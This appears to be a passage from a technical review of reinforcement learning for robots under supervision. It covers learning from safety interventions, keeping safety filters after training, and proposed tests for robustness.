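In the experiments, SAILR broke the safety limits far less often during training than three standard methods did, by orders of magnitude on the half-cheetah. But the half-cheetah's backup policy was to reset the robot, which isn't possible for a falling drone. The guarantees also depend on numerical risk estimates, which a human supervisor doesn't provide. However, SAILR records a stop as a penalty and the end of the episode, and this carries over directly to human supervision.

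### Learning only to avoid interventions

SAILR's learner also receives a reward for the task. Many supervised robots have no such reward and learn from the interventions alone, receiving −1 for every stop and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this signal often doesn't specify the robot's task. In a simulated landing task, an automatic supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained with one learning method, RLIF, avoided every stop by staying away from the ground.

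This policy has a perfect score when measured by the number of interventions, but a real drone that behaved the same way would stay in the air until its battery ran out and then come down without having learned to land.

Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The supervisor's behaviour determines how many policies are in the set with the fewest interventions. The set contains only an expert's policy if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the expert's, but it contains nearly every policy, including useless ones, if the supervisor stops only one dangerous action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues call an intervention strategy *informative* if all the policies in the set do about equally well at the task.

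A supervisor who intervenes only to prevent danger gives the robot little information about how to do its task. Intervening for every clumsy movement gives it more information, but makes the intervention log a poorer record of danger.

Their method, RIFT, fills the gap with an earlier policy π₀, for instance one trained on demonstrations. It maximises

Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × D(π, π₀) ]

Here φ is the probability of a stop, D measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of π₀, and ω sets the weight of that difference. The robot changes its earlier behavior where it leads to stops and otherwise mostly keeps it. With the same supervisor, RIFT learned to land.

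RIFT did better than RLIF in simulated landing, running and walking, especially when interventions were uninformative and the earlier policy was good. It also did better when the stop came several steps late, as it would with a human supervisor. But its performance depends on what the earlier policy has learned. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only to avoid stops, the success rate hardly changed from nearly 50%.

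All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, so the results don't show how the method handles people's inconsistency. RIFT also can't teach a robot to avoid a danger that the supervisor never notices. The robot isn't penalized for running into such a danger, and if π₀ already does so, the method encourages the robot to continue.

### Keeping the safeguard after training

If a policy depends on a safety filter, the developer can keep the filter in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same suitable filter can, in the long run, perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter, and its robots learn strategies that rarely trigger it. In this approach, the finished product is the policy and the filter together,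 so the policy doesn't have to be safe on its own.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), by contrast, suggests that developers may remove a protective filter once the robot has learned an optimal policy, or keep it as a monitor. If the robot hasn't learned from the filter's corrections, removing the filter can lead to very frequent collisions, as the collision rate of 98.3% shows.

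Keeping a software filter after training is the better default, since it takes little computation to run. A human supervisor is expensive, and most developers train a robot so that nobody has to watch it. Before the supervisor leaves, either the policy has to learn what the supervisor knew or software has to take over the job.

### Does protection make a robot more robust?

Goecks and colleagues argued that supervised exploration makes the policy more robust, but their experiment didn't test this. The opposing worry is that a robot protected from the consequences of failure won't learn to avoid failure.

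That worry is justified when the software records the supervisor's rescue as the robot's own action or discards the data from that moment, but much less so when it records each stop as a failure. The half-cheetah trained with several steps of planning learned to stay within its limits while hardly ever breaking them. A robot can learn not to hit a hand without ever hitting one, as long as the penalty for being stopped on the way there is large enough.

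An intervention carries less information than the accident it prevents. If every intervention gives a penalty of −1, the penalty is the same whether the supervisor prevented a scratched table or a broken finger, so the robot can't learn which one it must never cause. If the supervisor records a reason for each intervention, the software can set a larger penalty for danger to people.

The policy's data also end where the supervisor steps in. If the supervisor always takes over a metre above the ground, the drone's policy never flies the last metre of a bad approach. Copying the supervisor's corrections fills part of this gap, but it can make the robot worse at the ordinary task, as the earlier tests with human recoveries showed. It is therefore plausible that interventions make a policy robust to the kinds of trouble the supervisor corrected, but this is unproven for other kinds.

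### Tests that would tell

A direct test would start from a single training log. Researchers could train one policy to copy the corrections, a second to avoid what led to the stops, and a third that ignores the interventions, and then put all three through the same trials:

- **Without the supervisor.** Freeze the policy and let it work alone, in a simulator or with a padded dummy in place of a person. Where that is too dangerous, the supervisor can stay as a backstop, with every stop for danger counting as a failure.
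- **From near-failure states.** Restore the simulation to half a second, one second and two seconds before each takeover, and let the policy continue. Leave out the states from which no action could prevent the failure.
- **Under changed conditions.** Add people or obstacles, change the lighting, or weaken a motor. The policies that learned to work without a collision filter had no collisions with three robots, but collided in 2% to 13% of episodes with 16.

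A policy can forget what it learned earlier, so researchers should repeat these trials with versions saved at several points late in training, and again after any retraining. If the supervisor was always in view of the robot's cameras during training, researchers should run some trials with nobody in view, in case the policy has come to depend on seeing a person.

Comparing policies that rarely fail takes many trials. In the Pong test, the two rates of attempted catastrophe were 1.2% and 0.3% of episodes. Researchers would need about 1,400 episodes with each policy to have an 80% chance of telling those rates apart. That is practical in a simulator, but on a real arm with ten-second episodes it would take about four hours per policy, not counting resets.
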